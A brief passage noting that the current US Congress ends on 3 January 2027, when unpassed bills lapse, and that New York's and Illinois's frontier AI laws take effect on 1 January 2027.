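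The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws take effect on 1 January 2027.
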